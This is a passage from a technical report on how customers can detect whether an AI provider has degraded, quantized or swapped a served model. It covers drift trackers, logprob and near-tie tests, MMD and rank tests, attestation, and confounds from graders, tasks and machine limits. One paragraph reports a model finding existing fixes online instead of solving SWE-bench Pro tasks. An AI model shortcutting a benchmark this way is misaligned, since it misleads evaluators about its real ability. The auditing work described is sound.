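The median token count stayed between 588 and 606 in all three windows, a range of about 3 percent, while medium effort cut tokens by 26 percent. Anthropic therefore probably didn't switch these requests to medium effort or to Opus 5 during the 30 days, though accuracy alone couldn't rule that out.

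Token counts are more sensitive than accuracy to a reduction in reasoning. Less reasoning can shorten every answer, but it changes accuracy only on questions where the model needed the extra reasoning to succeed.

A change in token counts doesn't show that quality fell, since a more efficient model also uses fewer tokens. A loss of quality can also make answers longer, as Lian and colleagues found for some quantized models, so the tester should watch for changes in both directions. A lasting change is a good reason to run a larger accuracy test.

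A limit on reasoning that affects only the hardest questions may not change the median token count. If half of all answers use fewer than 600 tokens, a provider could stop all reasoning at 5,000 tokens without changing the median. Tracking the 90th percentile or the share of very long answers would help reveal such a limit.

A tester who always sets the effort explicitly would also miss a change to the default. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed Claude Code's default effort to medium in early March 2026. Users could raise it again in Claude Code, but some customers of the desktop app could not. Testers can run a few extra calls without the setting to see what ordinary users get.

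### AI Stupid Level

AI Stupid Level tests 25 models through their public APIs. It runs seven coding tasks every four hours, and long reasoning sessions and tool-use tasks once a day. Each set of tasks has its own detector, which uses the Page-Hinkley test. This test is closely related to CUSUM, but differs mainly in that it compares each day with the running average of all earlier days instead of a fixed baseline.

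For coding and reasoning, AI Stupid Level subtracts an allowance of 1 point from each day's fall below the running average, adds the rest to a total, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 30. A lasting 5-point fall adds about 4 points a day, so it should trigger an alarm after 7 or 8 days. A 2-point fall adds at most 1 point a day, so an alarm would take at least 30 days. The lower scores also pull down the running average, which makes the fall look smaller. According to the site, it will miss lasting falls of about 2 points or less.

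The site tested its detector by adding artificial falls to simulated scores.

| Daily standard deviation | 3-point fall detected within 30 days | 5-point fall detected within 30 days | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91%, median 18 days | 100%, median 8 days | None in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88%, median 15 days | 100%, median 7 days | One in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84%, median 11 days | 98%, median 5 days | One in about 180 days |

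If each of 75 detectors raised a false alarm once every 4,400 days on average, together they would produce one about every two months. Tool-use scores vary more than reasoning scores, so the site applies a stricter rule to them and raises an alarm only when the total stays above 50 points for three days in a row. The site estimates that this cuts false alarms on tool use from about two a month to one every three or four months. The drawback is that the rule detects a 3-point fall within 30 days less than half the time.

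A separate hourly test checks for sudden collapses. It compares the last 6 and 24 hours with the previous week and now requires a fall of at least 12 points with a p-value below 1 percent.

The coding score can also miss a decline because the site gives each task seven attempts and keeps the median result. If a model's success rate on a pass-or-fail task dropped from 90 to 80 percent, the median result would still be a pass about 97 percent of the time, down from nearly 100. A separate measure of consistency, worth 10 percent of the score, would capture part of the decline.

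On 8 November 2026, all 75 of AI Stupid Level's detectors were running and none had raised an alarm. This is useful evidence against a large recent decline, but not much evidence about the summer's price cuts, because the detectors start over whenever the site changes its tests. On 13 November, the site had only 50 to 52 days of comparable results for Claude Opus 5, going back to late September.

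AI Stupid Meter's older alarms deserve less trust than its current ones. In January 2026, lmmx published *How AI Stupid Meter Detects LLM Degradation*, an AI-written review of the site's code at the time. According to the lines the review quotes, the program subtracted the previous total from the new one before checking the alarm level, so a test meant to be cumulative used only the latest result.

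### MarginLab, Nerf Bench and other trackers

MarginLab tests Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the smallest changes that count as significant at the 5 percent level: 13.8 points for a day's 50 results, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for a month's roughly 1,400. Only a large fall would trigger a daily alarm, so the weekly and monthly figures are more useful. But running 30 daily tests, 4 weekly tests and 1 monthly test at that level would still produce between one and two false alarms a month on average.

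The daily threshold is close to 1.96 standard errors for a single score near 50 percent, so it seems to treat the baseline as exact. For a comparison of two separate samples of 50 tasks, the threshold would be almost 20 points. But if MarginLab uses the same tasks every day, the formula overstates the noise, as it does for Arnob's panel. Basing the threshold on how much scores vary across the tracker's own repeated runs would avoid both problems.

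MarginLab always uses the latest version of Claude Code, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. An alarm would mean that the product got worse for people who keep it up to date, but the cause could be either the model or Claude Code. An improvement to Claude Code could also hide a weaker model.

Nerf Bench raises an alarm when a model's score falls outside a 10 percent band twice in a row. If an unchanged model had a 5 percent chance of leaving the band in each run, the chance of two independent breaches in a row would be 0.25 percent. The rule filters out brief problems, but it would rarely detect a permanent 8 percent fall.

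Nerf Bench also includes cost in its score. If it measures cost in dollars, a price cut raises the score and could hide a loss of quality. An alarm could also mean that the model now uses more tokens to give equally good answers. The tasks are private, so providers can't easily train on them, but outsiders can't check the questions or the grading.

*Did They Nerf Claude?* runs 50 science questions twice a day through an ordinary Claude subscription. Its developers removed 27 runs from the published history. Six had used 200 questions instead of 50, and the other 21 had hit usage limits or failed partway through. Counting unfinished answers as wrong could have made quality appear to collapse suddenly. But deciding afterwards which runs to remove can bias the result, so a tester should write the exclusion rule before the first run.

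Some faults appear only in situations that a daily benchmark doesn't recreate. Anthropic described a Claude Code bug from spring 2026 that affected only stale sessions (conversations resumed after a break). A tracker that starts a new session for every question would never trigger this bug. It also got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

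## Checking whether the served model itself has changed

A benchmark score reveals a change in the model only if the number of right answers changes. Many answers can change while the score stays almost the same, as the flips in quantized models show. To test whether the model is the same, rather than whether it is as good, a customer can count every changed answer as evidence.

A one-letter prompt and a one-token answer can be enough to detect a change. Fine-tuning (further training) and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities of the next token on almost any prompt, including prompts unrelated to the customer's work. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of sampling GPT-4.1 every hour for a year at $332 with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions each time, and at 14 cents with the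 paper's one-token method.

### Build identifiers

The easiest evidence to check is a label that the provider attaches to each answer, such as OpenAI's now deprecated `system_fingerprint`. The label can change even if the weights haven't. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), the fingerprint also changes when the customer uses different request settings or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year.

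One model can also have several fingerprints at once. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes sending 100 identical requests to `gpt-4-turbo` in 2024 and getting back four fingerprints, which appeared 54, 32, 10 and 4 times. At those rates, a customer who logged one call before a price cut and one after would have a 59 percent chance of seeing two different fingerprints even if nothing had changed.

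A matching fingerprint also doesn't guarantee the same answer. In its own demonstration, OpenAI made five calls at temperature zero with the same seed, a number meant to make the random choices repeatable. All five had the same fingerprint but produced four different texts.

Fingerprints are more informative when you collect them from many calls and compare the whole set over time. On 29 April 2024, the forum user sent 100 requests to each of five dated snapshots and got only fingerprints that had not appeared before. Snapshots are supposed to keep the same weights, so OpenAI had more likely changed its servers or their configuration. A complete change of fingerprints like this is a good reason to run a more informative test.

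Model names give even less information. OpenAI lists only an undated name for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the name returned with each answer is unlikely to show whether the model changed when its price was cut.

### Logprob tracking

Some APIs return the logprobs of the most likely next tokens, often the top 20. These carry much more information than the token itself, because a probability can move from 0.89 to 0.84 without changing which token the model picks. But logprobs also vary slightly between identical requests to the same model, due to rounding and differences between GPUs, so a small difference doesn't prove that the model has changed.

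Chauvin and colleagues solve this by comparing averages.

1. The tester sends the prompt "x" several times before the suspected change and several times after it, each time requesting one token and its logprobs.
2. The tester averages each candidate token's logprob within each group. If a candidate is missing from one response, the lowest logprob in that response takes its place.
3. The test statistic *S* is the average absolute difference between the two groups' averages, taken over all the candidate tokens.
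4. The tester shuffles all the responses into two random groups many times and recalculates *S*. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as it was for the real groups.

Suppose three candidate tokens have average logprobs of −0.12, −2.30 and −5.00 before a price cut and −0.17, −2.00 and −4.90 after it. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, and their average, *S*, is 0.15. If only 2 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.15 or more, the p-value is 0.002. The shuffles show how large *S* can get from ordinary variation alone, so the tester doesn't have to assume that the variation follows a bell curve.

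To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They altered the models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise, in amounts from tiny to severe. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With ten samples per group, logprob tracking scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and an older test of whole answers 0.670. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so logprob tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost.

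Logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, was harder to detect. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (each being one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each set of 24 responses with the next 24, and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule suits a test that runs every hour. The test flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

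No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one suspected change was probably harmless. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the software that converts tokens to text.

The main obstacle is getting logprobs. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them. Those endpoints probably won't help much in testing a leading commercial model. In the developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user writes that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5 returned no logprobs. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* could get them from those two models, but only with reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Astra doesn't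 return them. Testing a model with its reasoning off can still reveal new weights, but not a new limit on how long it reasons.

### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

If an API returns only text, the tester can estimate a token's probability by counting how often it appears. For example, a model might answer a short prompt with "A" 50 percent of the time and "B" the rest of the time before a price cut, then answer "A" 65 percent of the time afterward.

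A tester who already knows the original 50 percent precisely needs about 85 new calls to detect the shift with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. With 85 calls, the standard error of a share near 50 percent is 0.5/√85, or 5.4 points, and the shift is about 2.8 times as large. A tester who makes the same number of calls before and after needs about 170 each time. At $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, 170 calls of ten input tokens and one output token each cost less than a cent in total.

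A lower temperature can reduce the number of calls dramatically. The model gives every token a score, called a logit, and the serving software divides the scores by the temperature *T* before turning them into probabilities. With only two possible tokens, the probability of "A" is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

where *d* is A's score minus B's. In an exact tie, *d* is zero and "A" has a 50 percent chance at any temperature above zero. A shift to 65 percent at temperature 1 means that *d* has risen to 0.62. At temperature 0.1, the same rise gives "A" a 99.8 percent chance. Now six calls are enough. The original model would give the same token six times in a row only 3 percent of the time, while the changed model would do so 99 percent of the time.

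This works only when the model's top answers are nearly tied. If the model strongly prefers "A", at a low temperature it will answer "A" every time, both before and after a small change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. As the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes undetectable on prompts with one top token, but with rare exceptions it becomes ever easier to detect on prompts where the top tokens are tied.

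Their method, B3IT, first finds such prompts by sending random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one first token. It then samples each chosen prompt 50 times to record a baseline. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small variations between identical requests make them fairly common. The researchers found at least one such prompt on 73 percent of 131 endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 78 percent after trying more prompts and allowing some models to reason.

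Each later check samples five prompts three times each. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two tokens will give the same token three times in a row 25 percent of the time, so checking only one prompt would cause frequent false alarms. The model would repeat a token on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks. Using several prompts also helps if a change doesn't affect one of them. Chauvin and colleagues found that sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

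B3IT detected alterations to nine open-weight models with an AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks at that level of accuracy would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best other text-only method had an AUC of 0.61 at about the same cost. When the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes has a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model. Together had announced the switch publicly, as Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, but detecting it is still useful evidence that the method works on a live service, because the test used only the model's answers.

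These results come from 131 cheap endpoints, which cost at most $0.50 per million tokens, averaging the input and output prices. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, at an average of $0.70 after its price cut, would have been too expensive to include. Some expensive models are also harder to test. Customers can't lower GPT-6 Astra's temperature, so a near-tie there is more likely to take 85 calls than six. Hidden reasoning also makes testing harder, because the first token the customer sees is no longer the first one the model wrote. B3IT failed on two endpoints for this reason.

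Near-tie prompts are also the most sensitive to rounding. If the share of "A" depends on how busy the server is, a baseline recorded in one quiet hour will produce a false alarm during a busy one. The baseline calls should therefore be spread across different times of day on several days.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare longer samples of text. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

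MMD = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the reference model to the same prompt, *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the API, and *k* measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. Suppose two reference answers match at 30 percent of positions on average, two API answers at 34 percent, and a reference answer and an API answer at 29 percent. The MMD is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06. If both sources had the same distribution of answers, the three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero. Shuffling the answers between the two groups gives a p-value, as in logprob tracking.

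In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. Power was lower when the test compared characters instead of tokens, as audits often must because many APIs return only text.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints, run by nine providers, that served four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint counted as different only if its answers differed at the 1 percent significance level from those of both the full-precision model and a 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints differed. Each audit on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

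The MMD also measures how large a difference is. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization but still passed every test, so passing doesn't prove that a provider serves unmodified weights. Liang is a co-founder of Together, as disclosed in the paper.

Testers can apply the same idea to other features of an answer. *You've Changed* compares the distributions of linguistic features in two samples of text, while *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses in a fixed set of situations.

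### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The rank-based uniformity test needs a local copy of the model but only one API answer per prompt. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the local copy to generate 100 answers to the same prompt. For each of the 101 answers, they find where each token ranked in the local model's list of likely tokens, then average the logarithms of those ranks to get a score.

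The next step is to find where the API's answer falls among the local ones. If 37 of the 100 local answers have a lower score, its rank is 0.37. When the API runs the same model with the same settings, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly. The test sorts the *n* ranks and adds up their squared distances from an evenly spaced set:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

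where *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th smallest rank. A large ω² means that the API's answers are too often unusually predictable or unusually surprising to the local model.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to an altered model from none to all, and averaged each test's power (its chance of detecting the change) over that range. With 100 API answers of up to 30 tokens, the rank test's average power was 0.392 against a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.214 for the MMD test. Against an 8-bit version, the rank test's average power was only 0.049, which is no better than chance because the test raises a false alarm about 5 percent of the time anyway.

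The scores also depend on the prompts. On programming prompts, the rank test's score for 4-bit Gemma fell to 0.136, slightly below the MMD test's 0.170. But the rank test was less sensitive to a harmless difference in formatting. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of a Mistral model's answers, which shifted every character by one position, and the MMD test detected a difference every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test detected a difference only 21 percent of the time.

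### When only some requests go to another model

A provider may send requests to a second model only at busy times, or only for some kinds of prompts. If one request in ten goes to that model, and it answers "A" 65 percent of the time, the overall share of "A" rises from 50 to 51.5 percent. This shift is a tenth of what it would be if every request went to the second model, so detecting it takes about 100 times as many calls, roughly 8,700 instead of 85.

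Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the same problem with whole answers. They mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from an 8-bit version of it. When 20 percent came from the 8-bit version, the MMD test detected the mixture only about 5 percent of the time, which is also its false-alarm rate.

Other simple checks failed even when every answer came from the quantized model. Text classifiers that can usually tell different models apart were right about half the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. When models were asked to identify themselves, their answers often gave the correct family and developer, but gave the correct size or precision less than 5 percent of the time.

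Comparing the API's logprobs with those of a reference copy was the strongest software method in the study, but it was limited because the logprobs of identical weights varied with the GPU and the serving software. Identical settings didn't guarantee identical text either. On 100 test prompts at temperature zero, no API's answers exactly matched a local copy's.

A provider that recognises test prompts can answer them with the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to customers reliably catches a provider determined to avoid detection.

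*API-TAIL* (2026) makes progress on detecting partial substitution in open-weight models. Honest providers run the same weights with different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeated words, often without documenting them. A test has to allow for these differences to avoid flagging honest providers, but doing so may make it too weak to detect anything. When the researchers calibrated the MMD and rank tests this way, neither could detect a 10 percent substitution with 200 requests.

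The new method distinguishes partial substitution, which affects only some of a provider's answers, from a setting, which affects all of them. It uses a local copy of the claimed model to score how surprising each answer is, then adjusts a single temperature so that the batch as a whole looks typical. Finally, it counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. Too many suggest that a second model wrote part of the batch.

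On 26 endpoints that served the advertised model, the method's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 percent. With 200 requests and 10 percent substitution, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 tests. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. But the method can miss a substitute that closely resembles the real model. When the substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was the previous version, served by the developer's own platform with ordinary settings, the method never detected 10 percent substitution and detected 25 percent substitution only 7 percent of the time.

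### What trusted hardware would add

A provider could prove which model it runs, so that customers don't have to infer it from the answers. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can produce a signed record, called an attestation, of the software and data loaded into it. The record can include a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. The customer checks the hardware maker's signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

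Cai and colleagues measured how much the protected mode slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, total speed fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3 percent. With one request at a time, it fell by about 15 percent. The 3 percent figure is more relevant to a busy provider.

Attestation would help most with closed models. If the hash stayed the same through a price cut, the provider could show, without revealing the weights, that it hadn't changed them. The signed record would also have to cover the serving software, and every machine that answers the customer's requests would need to provide one. Otherwise the provider could keep the weights and change how it runs them, or attest one machine and send the traffic to another. Customers would need to trust the hardware maker, and outsiders would need to be able to inspect the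 software behind the record.

A provider could cooperate to a lesser degree by sharing the random seed. *DiFR* (2025) uses the seed to make a trusted copy of the model repeat the provider's random choices, so the auditor can compare individual tokens instead of distributions. The auditor again needs a copy of the weights.

### What a detected change means

None of these tests measures quality. The missing space in the Mistral answers was a real difference between two services, but it had nothing to do with the model's ability. The tests can also flag an improvement. OpenAI fixed the image bug in GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, and a test that compared answers to image prompts before and after the fix could have raised an alarm.

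A larger MMD doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between pairs of services explained only 39 percent of the variation in their accuracy differences on programming problems. After an alarm, the customer therefore still has to run the quality panel. The customer can use the date of the alarm to compare results before and after, as long as the tests use new answers.

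The tests also differ in what they need for comparison, which rules some of them out for closed models.

| Method | What it needs from the API | What it compares the answers with | Usable on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | Earlier responses | Yes, if the API returns logprobs |
| B3IT | A low temperature and a visible first token | Earlier responses | Yes, if the API allows both |
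| Model equality testing | Text | Earlier answers or a reference copy | Yes, with earlier answers |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | A local copy of the weights | No |
| *API-TAIL* | Text | A local copy of the weights | No |

A customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can also use the developer's own API as the reference. *KBF* (2026) does this with factual questions near the limit of what the model knows, where a cheaper model is likely to answer differently. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 simulated substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. But this method can't reveal a change the developer makes to its own API, because the reference would change too.

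A customer who buys a closed model directly from its developer can only compare samples from different dates. If the developer has served a quantized version since launch, the earlier and later samples will match. Several of these methods would have needed only a few hundred short answers from before Luna's price cut to test whether the model changed at that point, but nobody can collect those answers now.

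## Ruling out changes in the tasks, the grading and the test software

A benchmark score can fall even if the model stays the same, because the score also depends on the questions, the prompts, the tools, the grader and the machine that runs the test.

| What changed | How the score falls | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of requests | More of the work is hard | Compare scores within each type of request, or resend saved requests |
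| Prompt | An edit drops or muddles an instruction | Run the old prompt on the current model |
| Tools and web pages | A page disappears or a tool returns something different | Rerun a known solution, or use saved copies |
| Grader | A new version or grading prompt is stricter | Regrade old answers with the current grader |
| Answer key | The right answer has changed, or someone edited the key | Review every question whose grade changed |
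| Test machine | Runs exceed a memory or time limit | Count crashes and timeouts separately |
| Users' expectations | People notice more faults as they use the model more | Show them old and new answers without dates |

### Cheaper tokens bring in harder work

Suppose a model succeeds at 90 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones. If 80 percent of its tasks are easy, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 percent. If the share of easy tasks falls to 60 percent, the success rate drops 6 points, to 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent, even though the model hasn't changed.

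A price cut can cause this shift. Suppose fixing a bug is worth $1 to a company and each attempt by a coding agent costs 80 cents. An attempt on an easy bug is worth 90 cents on average, so the company sends it to the agent. An attempt on a hard bug is worth only 60 cents, so the company doesn't. After an 80 percent price cut, an attempt costs 16 cents, and both easy and hard bugs are worth trying. The agent's success rate falls because the company now gives it the hard bugs too.

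*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same effect: lower prices make new kinds of work worth running. The effect may be small in practice. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the gateway OpenRouter, found that overall demand responded little to price, but it also found some evidence that people used very cheap models for far more tasks. New work can also move over from other models, as when Willison switched a demonstration site to Luna.

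To separate the two effects, the customer can score each type of request and weight the new scores by the old mix. Suppose the mix was 80 percent easy tasks and 20 percent hard ones before the price cut and is 60/40 now, and the model now succeeds on 88 percent of the easy tasks and 58 percent of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 76 percent, down from 84. With the old mix it would be 82 percent, so the change in mix accounts for 6 of the 8 points lost, and lower success within each type accounts for the other 2.

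An easier mix of tasks can hide a loss in the same way. If the model gets 5 points worse on both easy and hard tasks while the share of easy tasks rises from 80 to 95 percent, the overall rate falls only from 84 to 83.5 percent.

The customer should sort requests by something known before the model answers, such as the topic or the length of the prompt. Sorting by the number of tokens the model used would mix up the task's difficulty with the model's behaviour. Even a careful sort can miss a shift within a category, for example if the hard bugs get harder. A fixed panel avoids this problem, as does resending a sample of requests saved from before the price cut.

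### Prompts, tools and answer keys

Developers often edit a product's prompts between two tests, and the provider can also edit the prompts in a finished product. A customer who kept the old prompt can run it and the new one on the current model on the same day. The difference between the scores is the effect of the edit on that model.

The same prompt edit can affect models differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used language models to grade research proposals and reworded the grading prompt without changing its meaning. The rewording made no difference to the scores from Mistral Small 3.1, but it made the scores from its successor, version 3.2, about 70 percent more spread out. An edit that made no difference in an earlier test may therefore affect the scores now.

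Tests that use the internet can change even when the tester changes nothing. Terminal-Bench is a public benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. Its developers had frozen the software for each task, but in May 2026 they found nine tasks that relied on outside resources that had since changed. They fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks in all (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In one, the instructions specified code for one database system, but the tests were written for another.

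A web page can also contain the answer to a task. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to SWE-bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects. In 63 percent of the successful solutions, the model had found the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' later history, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. If a page containing an answer went offline between two tests, the score could drop too.

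The tester can save the web pages and tool results and give the model the same copies each time. Where that isn't practical, they can rerun each task's known solution on every test day. If the known solution fails, something other than the model has broken.

Answer keys can go out of date. Suppose a panel asks a model with web search for the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna, and the tester wrote the key in mid-July 2026. From 30 July the right answer is $0.20, but the key still lists $1. A key that was wrong from the start, like some in LiveNerf's panel, won't by itself lower an unchanged model's score, but correcting it between the two tests can.

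Revising a public benchmark can also change a model's score. After the May fixes to Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code scored 12.1 percentage points higher, the largest gain among 14 combinations of model and agent software that Snorkel AI listed. Anyone who compared a score on version 2.0 with a later one on version 2.1 could have missed a 12-point loss, because the fixes would have offset it.

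Removing questions can lower a score too. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the tester drops ten that it always answers correctly, its score falls to 70 out of 90, or 78 percent. Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks and fixed 19 in version 4.0. With that version it also adopted a numbering system that customers could copy for their own panels. When the first number changes, testers must run the models again. When the second changes, they need only regrade the saved results, and when the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

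### When the grader changes

Many testers use a language model to grade answers, and a new version of the grader can change the scores by more than a real regression would. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade the same 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5.

A change in the grader's strictness might not show up when you check whether it agrees with people about which essays are better. The correlation with human scores was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6, so the two versions ranked the essays about equally well even though one was stricter.

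Newer graders sometimes give higher scores than older ones. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored the essays 125 points higher than Nova Lite did, which could have hidden a real decline in the model being tested. In Zhang and Yang's tests, Qwen 3.6 gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments addressed the details of each one. Its scores were nearly useless, but a tester who looked only at the average would have concluded that it had become more generous.

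To detect changes in the grader, the tester can save a set of answers, called anchors, and have the current grader mark them again at regular intervals. The answers stay the same, so if their scores move by more than chance would explain, the grader has changed. If people score the anchors too, their scores help the tester decide which version of the grader is closer to the intended standard.

The number of anchors needed depends on the size of the change that matters. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli could detect four of the study's five version changes at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a 19-point shift between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

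Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a product that a language model grades continuously. Replacing the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors (previously graded answers), and one regraded for every five places in the stream of new answers, the system detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, and one regraded for every 20 places, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

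With too few anchors, a tester can also mistake a change in the grader for a change in the product. When Li made the grader harsher by 0.25 points, the smaller set of anchors showed the change so slowly that the system attributed it to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

The fix depends on how the grader changed. If all the scores moved by about the same amount, the tester can subtract the shift. If the new grader ranks the answers differently, adjusting the old scores won't work, and the tester has to regrade the old answers. A grader that gives nearly everything the same score needs to be replaced.

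### Regrading old and new answers together

If the tester saved the raw answers, regrading the old and new ones together, as suggested earlier, largely avoids these problems. It takes four steps:

1. Collect the answers from before and after the suspected change, and remove dates, model names and anything else that shows when the model wrote them.
2. Shuffle the answers and include some of them twice.
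3. Have the same grader mark them all, with the same instructions.
4. Restore the dates and compare the two sets question by question.

The duplicates show how often the grader gives the same answer different grades. Hiding the dates matters most with human graders, who may mark the newer answers more harshly if they have heard that the model got worse.

Suppose the old answers originally scored 76 percent, and the new answers score 70 percent with the current grader. If the current grader gives the old answers 71 percent, the change in the grader accounts for 5 of the 6 percentage points lost. The model getting worse could account for the remaining point.

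The grader may still be able to distinguish the two sets if, say, the new answers are longer or use more headings. The grades could then reflect style instead of content. A person can check for this by reviewing some of the questions where the two answers got different grades. Regrading also can't correct for a missing web page or an overloaded machine, because those affect the answers themselves.

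### Machine limits in agent tests

A coding agent installs software, runs programs and tests its work, so its score depends partly on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six settings for computing resources. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks were the same each time. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones, a larger gap than many price-cut tests are meant to detect.

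Under the strictest limits, the system stopped any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even for a moment, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8 percent of tasks. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1 percent, but the success rate didn't change significantly, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Above that level, the extra resources helped the agent solve more tasks. The success rate rose by almost 4 points, while errors fell by another 1.6. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages, which worked under generous limits but used too much memory under tight ones. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory.

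The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points over 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the API is slower when it's busy, but it hasn't measured the variation. It advises readers to doubt differences of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the test setups match.

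A price cut can contribute to this problem. If a tester responds to cheaper tokens by running twice as many agents at once on the same machine, each agent gets less memory and more of them may crash.

The tester should record the memory, processor and time limits with every result and keep them fixed. Leaving out runs that crash would be misleading, since many of those tasks would have failed anyway. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks and six others crash, leaving out the six raises its score from 50 to 53 percent. It is better to rerun those tasks with more memory, and to do the same for the baseline.

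### Comparison models

When the tester can't tell what else has changed, it can help to run a comparison model, one that hasn't changed, on the same panel at the same times as the suspect model. If the suspect model's score falls from 82 to 78 percent and the comparison model's falls from 81 to 79, subtracting the comparison model's 2-point fall from the suspect model's 4-point fall leaves a 2-point fall in the suspect model.

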